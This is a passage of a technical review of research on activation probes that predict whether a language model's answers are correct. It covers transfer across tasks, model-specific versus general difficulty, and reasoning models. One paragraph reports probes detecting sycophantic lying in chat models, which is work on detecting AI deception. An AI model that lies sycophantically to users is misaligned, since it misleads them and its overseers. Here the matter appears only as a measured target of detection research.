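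The 0.98 is less informative than it seems because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test set. One probe was trained on that kind of data and ranks it nearly perfectly, so a probe that agrees with it must rank the data well too. Training that probe also requires labels from the new domain, so an operator can't use the measure to predict whether a trivia probe will work on an unlabelled task.

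Some evidence suggests that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't use the general direction much. The team added directions to its activations and measured the log-probability of the right answer to a factual question minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small. One explanation the team offers is that a general direction is a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones influence what the model writes.

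All these experiments use true and false statements or deliberate lies, where the model may well have the right answer. Orgad, Azizian and their colleagues studied mistakes the model makes while trying to answer. A direction that separates "Paris is the capital of France" from "Berlin is the capital of France" may be little help in detecting an error in a long calculation, so the 2026 results don't overturn the earlier failures on mathematics, though they do remove one of the arguments based on those failures.

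Chat training also changes the geometry. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. This adds to the doubt about whether the 2022 transfer results hold for assistants.

### Tasks left out of training

Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their seven datasets at a time and tested them on the seventh, and performance fell substantially on every dataset left out. They then used some labelled data from the missing task to find the best weighted sum of the six other probes, but this still did worse than a probe trained directly on that task. A probe with 16 small networks and a mechanism to route each activation among them did no better than a linear one.

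A single probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the task-specific probes, and so did the plain sum of the seven separate probes. The team treats this as further proof that the probe directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions should have interfered with each other. The result is equally an example of one direction that works on seven tasks, though the failures on left-out tasks suggest that this direction is a sum of task-specific signals.

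Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, got a more hopeful result with many more datasets. They first trained probes only on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions for measuring truthfulness, and then on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task. They tested both on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds of task: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. Half of the answers in each set are wrong, so guessing gives 50 percent. The figures are accuracies for Llama 2 7B Chat.

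| Method | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on 41 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, logistic regression | 54.4 | 69.2 |
| Probe, difference of averages | 50.7 | 70.5 |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 56.5 | 77.7 |
| Model asked whether the answer is correct | 63.3 | 64.8 |

Probes trained on one dataset did worse on other tasks than simply asking the model. Fine-tuning the whole network, the method closest to the 2022 one, was hardly better, although it scored 79.5 percent on TruthfulQA, the dataset it was trained on. Probes trained on 41 datasets did better than asking the model. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The 2022 classifier's improvement on GSM8K after training on four tasks instead of one looks like a small case of the same effect.

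Some of the poor accuracy after training on TruthfulQA may come from the cutoff. Liu and colleagues count an answer as correct if its score is above zero, and they report no AUROC. The probe could therefore have ranked answers well but had low accuracy because the cutoff was misplaced, as happened with some of the trivia-trained probes on open models. If so, training on many datasets would have corrected the cutoff as well as the direction.

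One of the 14 training tasks consists of questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions with the answers rewritten as full sentences. These questions overlap with two of the test sets, so those two are not fully unseen tasks. The result doesn't depend on this overlap, since the difference-of-averages probe still averages about 70 percent without the three factual sets.

The bigger reservation is that the model didn't write the answers. Liu and colleagues took wrong answers from multiple-choice options or had GPT-4 invent plausible ones. A probe can do well on these by detecting that a statement looks odd, which should work less well on a model's own mistakes, since those were probable enough for it to generate. That may be part of why Azizian and colleagues, who used the models' own answers, found larger losses. But they also used six training sets rather than 41, so the two studies don't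 isolate the cause.

Azizian and colleagues measured the downside of using a probe cautiously on unfamiliar questions. They tried to keep the share of wrong answers that the probe accepted below 30 percent on the held-out dataset.

| Way of setting the cutoff | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
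| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Conformal prediction sets the cutoff on labelled examples so that the error rate stays under the limit, provided that new questions resemble those examples. The standard version met the limit on average but exceeded it by a wide margin in the worst fifth of cases, because the new task didn't resemble the old ones. The version for several tasks stayed under the limit but rejected three out of four correct answers.

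## Model-specific knowledge or general difficulty: two tests

A classifier that predicts correctness on every task could still be detecting how hard the questions are rather than what the model knows. If it gives an obscure trivia question a low score, it may have learned that the question is hard for anyone, or that this particular model lacks the answer. It's hard to tell which from trivia labels, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

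### Why the two would transfer differently

A question about a small Welsh village is hard for most language models, but a model trained on Welsh newspapers might answer it correctly. A predictor of general difficulty would give the question a low score for every model, while one that tracks its own model's knowledge would give it a high score for the model trained on the newspapers.

Difficulty cues learned from trivia, such as rare names, should help predict another model's success, since other models also struggle with rare names. But they reveal little about a math word problem written in common words. The classifiers that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on text embeddings likewise did well on new trivia and badly on arithmetic. By contrast, an internal sign that the network has retrieved a fact would be of little use for predicting another model's success, but it could carry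 over to any task where the network produces the same sign.

*Generalized Correctness Models* reported results consistent with predictors mostly learning difficulty. Its predictors read the model's response as well as the question. One trained on the successes and failures of eight models reached an AUROC of 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.857 for one trained on Llama 3.1 8B alone. The eight-model predictor also transferred better to new models than to new datasets. Difficulty cues can sometimes transfer between tasks, though. If the 2022 classifier ranked sums well because it had learned from trivia to give unfamiliar text a low score, it used a cue about difficulty, not about its own model.

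### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that a P(IK) classifier could be learning how hard a question is in general. To find out, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on a single copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then fine-tuned each model on TriviaQA as a P(IK) classifier.

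Models A and B got many of the same questions right, so the team looked at the test questions that only one model got right, 650 for A and 826 for B.

| Average score | From A's classifier | From B's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| On the 650 questions that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| On the 826 questions that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each classifier gives higher scores to the questions its own model can answer, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. Shared difficulty can't produce both gaps. Suppose A's questions look easier to both classifiers by an amount $\Delta$, and each classifier also adds $m$ to the questions its own model can answer. Then

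$$\text{gap}_A = m + \Delta, \qquad \text{gap}_B = m - \Delta, \qquad \frac{\text{gap}_A + \text{gap}_B}{2} = m$$

so the average gap, about 6 points, measures the model-specific part whatever $\Delta$ is.

The gap is small, and all four averages are below 0.5, even those for questions that the classifier's own model got right. Luck may have shrunk the gap somewhat, because a question that both models have an even chance of answering correctly can end up in either group, and a good classifier would score it the same for both models.

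The gap also doesn't prove that a classifier has access to its own model's state. A's classifier learned from A's record of successes, and anyone with that record could notice, for example, that A does badly on sport. To address this, the team ran a second experiment in which they fine-tuned each pretrained model once on A's labels and once on B's. They tested each of the four resulting classifiers on the labels of the model it had learned to predict. The table gives AUROC and then Brier score.

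| | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier starts from A | 0.8633 / 0.1491 | 0.8460 / 0.1582 |
| Classifier starts from B | 0.8631 / 0.1497 | 0.8717 / 0.1443 |

If self-knowledge helped, a classifier should predict a model's success better when it starts from that model. Starting from B was better by 0.026 for predicting B's success, but the choice of starting model made no difference for predicting A's. Kadavath and colleagues call the result mixed but encouraging, and they found much the same on the questions where the models differ.

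B may simply be a slightly better starting point. If starting from B adds $g$ to the AUROC on either set of labels, and starting from the model being predicted adds $s$, then $s - g = 0.0002$ and $s + g = 0.0257$. Both $s$ and $g$ are then about 0.013, under 4 percent of the classifiers' lead over chance. The table has no error bars, so $s$ could also be zero.

The two models had the same architecture and shared their best training data, so their self-knowledge had little room to differ. The experiment also covers only trivia. Nobody checked whether the model-specific part of the scores is the part that carries over to arithmetic or code.

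### The comparison on open models

*Generalized Correctness Models* repeated the swap with two larger and less similar models on MMLU exam questions. Given only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success with 78.2 percent accuracy. The study concludes that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama3-70B answers 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model's predictions, and these two figures can't show whether self-knowledge exists.

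In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a difference between facts and mathematics, measured by AUROC. They trained linear probes on activations from the end of the question to predict each model's success from either its own activations or those of other models. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. The team suspected that agreement between models was hiding one, because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

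The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the model's own activations minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's activations, averaged over layers.

| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models differ | MATH, models differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

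On trivia, a model's own activations helped in all four cases once the questions the models agreed on were removed. They never helped on MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM1K, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, the other models' activations mostly worked better, although those comparisons use only 142 to 216 questions each.

The trivia advantage is real but tiny. Ashuach and colleagues also report each lead as a share of the distance between the other model's AUROC and 1. From these shares, one can calculate that probes on a model's own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the questions where models differ. The test also exaggerates their advantage. On these questions, one model succeeds exactly when the other fails, so any information in the other model's activations about its own success leads to wrong predictions about the first model and widens the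 gap.

The team then reduced the questions to their names and nouns and retrained the probes. On factual questions and MATH, the probes kept much of their predictive power, so that part came from how familiar the things in the question were. On GSM1K they didn't, because prediction there depends on how the parts of the problem relate to each other.

That may explain the weak transfer from trivia to word problems. Word problems involve familiar things like apples, shoppers and dollars, so a classifier that learned to judge familiarity can't use it to tell which problems the model will solve. Anything model-specific it learned seems to concern recall, which word problems hardly require. But this doesn't explain why the 2022 trivia-only classifier mostly scored GSM8K problems too low, since familiar words should have led it to score them too high.

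### Probes trained directly on mathematics and code

If probes trained on trivia learn the wrong cues, training them on the target task should work better. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on mathematics and code, using activations from the end of the prompt. They counted a mathematics problem as solved if the most common of five answers was right, and a LiveCodeBench problem as solved if at least one of five programs passed its tests. Their baselines used only the number of words in the question or how often each word occurs.

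| Model | Share solved | AUROC, probe | AUROC, word frequencies | AUROC, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 76% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 83% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
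| *LiveCodeBench* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, all three settings | 77–79% | 0.67–0.71 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.60–0.64 |

In mathematics, the probes' AUROCs are 0.06 to 0.16 higher than the better baseline's. These AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The shares of problems solved are for MATH alone.

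On code, the probes beat surface features by at most 0.06, and for the DeepSeek model word frequencies did better. The paper's summary describes the probes as "substantially outperforming" such features, which is fair for mathematics but not for code. The smallest coding model solved about 48 of the 341 programming problems in the test set, so the probe's score of 0.91 for that model has a standard error of about 0.03. Its 0.05 lead over word frequencies could be partly chance.

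The mathematics averages have a similar weakness. The AIME set has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average as the 5,000 from MATH. Qwen2.5 1.5B solved one of the 30, so its AUROC there depends entirely on where the probe ranked that problem. The probe ranked it above 27 of the 29 unsolved problems, which gives the reported 0.931. Without AIME, the model's average drops from 0.85 to about 0.80.

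### Problems that students had already rated

Lugoloobi and colleagues could also compare which problems are hard for a model with which are hard for people, because about 4,000 of their problems came from the American Mathematics Competitions and had difficulty ratings. The ratings come from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each problem is from which students solved it.

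The team trained one set of probes to predict the students' ratings and another to predict the model's success rate over repeated attempts. They scored both by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the actual order and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Rank correlation | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | medium | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
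| Students' difficulty, word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The activations seem to contain more information about what students find hard than about what the model can do. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the students' ratings are based on a great many answers, while GPT-OSS-20B's success rates are based on five attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 80 percent of the time, there is about a one in three chance that it will succeed on all five attempts, and the problem will then get the same label as one the model always solves. Because of this noise, no probe could predict the labels perfectly.

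Difficulty for the model still differs from difficulty for students. At every reasoning setting, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's successes predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did. As the model reasoned longer, the correlation between the probe's ranking and the students' fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode a model-specific notion of difficulty. They showed that it differs from human difficulty, but a problem that is unusually hard for GPT-OSS-20B may be hard for language models in general. Separating model-specific difficulty from difficulty for all language models would require predicting one model's success from another's activations, as Ashuach and colleagues did. In mathematics, the other model's activations predicted success as well as the model's own.

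### Longer reasoning and weaker prediction

Splitting the averages into their parts changes the picture of GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 0.78 to 0.64 a good deal.

| Test set | Problems | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| *Average of these three* | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
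| American Mathematics Competitions | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

On MATH, the largest set, prediction didn't get worse. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model solved 28 of the 30 problems at the high setting, so the 0.375 there reflects how the probe ranked two failures. Without AIME, the average falls from 0.81 to 0.77.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that a small non-linear probe partly recovers the lost accuracy at the high setting, averaging 0.76. That gain depends on the same two failures. The non-linear probe scored 0.858 on AIME but did worse than the linear probe on MATH (0.823) and GSM8K (0.610).

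The students' competition problems, which are not in the average, are better evidence that longer reasoning weakens prediction. AUROC fell by 0.10 on these nearly 3,000 problems. The activations may hold less information about a long solution, or longer reasoning may fix the most predictable failures and leave only unusual ones. The team's explanation is that GPT-OSS-20B writes longer solutions to problems students find hard, including many it solves reliably, so solution length is a poor guide to its chance of success.

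The 2022 study used almost only pretrained models, but instruction training doesn't seem to destroy the signal. Lugoloobi and colleagues probed four versions of Qwen2.5 7B. The base version gave an AUROC of 0.769 on MATH and 0.666 on GSM8K, and the instruction-trained version gave 0.838 and 0.777. A version distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model was no better than the base, at 0.739 and 0.640.

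### The signal that a trivia probe misses

An appendix to the same study reports how well the probes transfer from one mathematics dataset to another. The table leaves out AIME because it is too small for a fair comparison.

| AUROC | Tested on MATH, trained on MATH | Tested on MATH, trained on GSM8K | Tested on GSM8K, trained on GSM8K | Tested on GSM8K, trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.762 | 0.727 |
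| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.758 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.739 | 0.589 | 0.640 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.845 | 0.662 | 0.761 | 0.710 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.850 | 0.540 | 0.629 | 0.725 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.860 | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.692 |

Probes trained on MATH reached 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K for all models except the DeepSeek one. For GPT-OSS-20B at the medium setting, the MATH probe beat the probe trained on GSM8K itself, probably because MATH offers more failures to learn from. Probes trained on GSM8K transferred less reliably to MATH.

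The trivia directions of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K. Probes trained on mathematics can find information about success on word problems in the activations, so the trivia directions' low scores don't show that it is absent. These probes also detect more than the length of the problem. For the two Qwen2.5-Math models on GSM8K, they reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for length and slightly less for word frequencies.

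The two studies defined success on GSM8K differently, which weakens the comparison. Models in the trivia study had to answer immediately, while those in the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues could write out their reasoning. A cleaner test would train a trivia probe and a mathematics probe on the same model with the same prompts.

The same argument applies to code, but less strongly. The 2022 trivia-only classifier reached only 0.687 on Python functions, and classifiers trained directly on programming problems can clearly do much better. But word frequencies alone came fairly close to that performance on LiveCodeBench, so the trivia-only classifier may do worse largely because it hasn't learned which words go with hard programming problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a mathematics probe works on code.

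A usable signal need not involve self-knowledge either. The team used its probes to send each problem to one of five models or settings, by choosing the model $i$ with the highest

$$\hat{p}_i - \lambda \hat{c}_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted chance of success, $\hat{c}_i$ the expected cost and $\lambda$ the weight given to cost. They report savings of up to 70 percent on MATH, measured against the most expensive option, which solved 92.0 percent of the problems for $40. But GPT-OSS-20B at the medium setting solved 91.4 percent for $11.78 on its own, and the router's closest match solved 91.7 percent for $10.35. Against that option the saving is about 12 percent. A good estimate of general difficulty might achieve something similar, as long as it sent the hard problems to the stronger models.

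### Forty-eight tokens into the reasoning

Comparing two answers to the same question rules out difficulty entirely as an explanation. Unlike a P(IK) classifier, a probe can make this comparison once the model has started to reason. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests this approach on Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions are synthetic logic puzzles that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

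The probe used activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758. The model's own token probabilities reached only 0.515. The analysis excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens.

Most of that lead disappeared in a second experiment on 1,164 harder puzzles, where the baseline also used six facts about each question, including prompt length and the number of proof steps. The baseline reached 0.681 and the activations 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, and the 95 percent interval for the improvement runs from −0.006 to 0.109. So across questions, difficulty may account for much of what the probe predicts.

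On 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74 percent of the time. The baseline did so 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The probe seems to detect answers that are heading for an early, wrong conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, it scored the right answer higher 76 percent of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, and 52 percent of the time otherwise.

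The author's main caveat is that the study doesn't show that the model itself uses this information, hence the term "proto-introspection" in the title. The information also isn't hidden, since a separate language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as plain text did about as well on the 73 pairs. Results for a second version of the model on the logic puzzles were inconclusive. On GSM8K, where Ouro-RLTT rarely fails, the probe picked the right answer in 53 percent of 253 pairs, with an interval of 45 to 61 percent.
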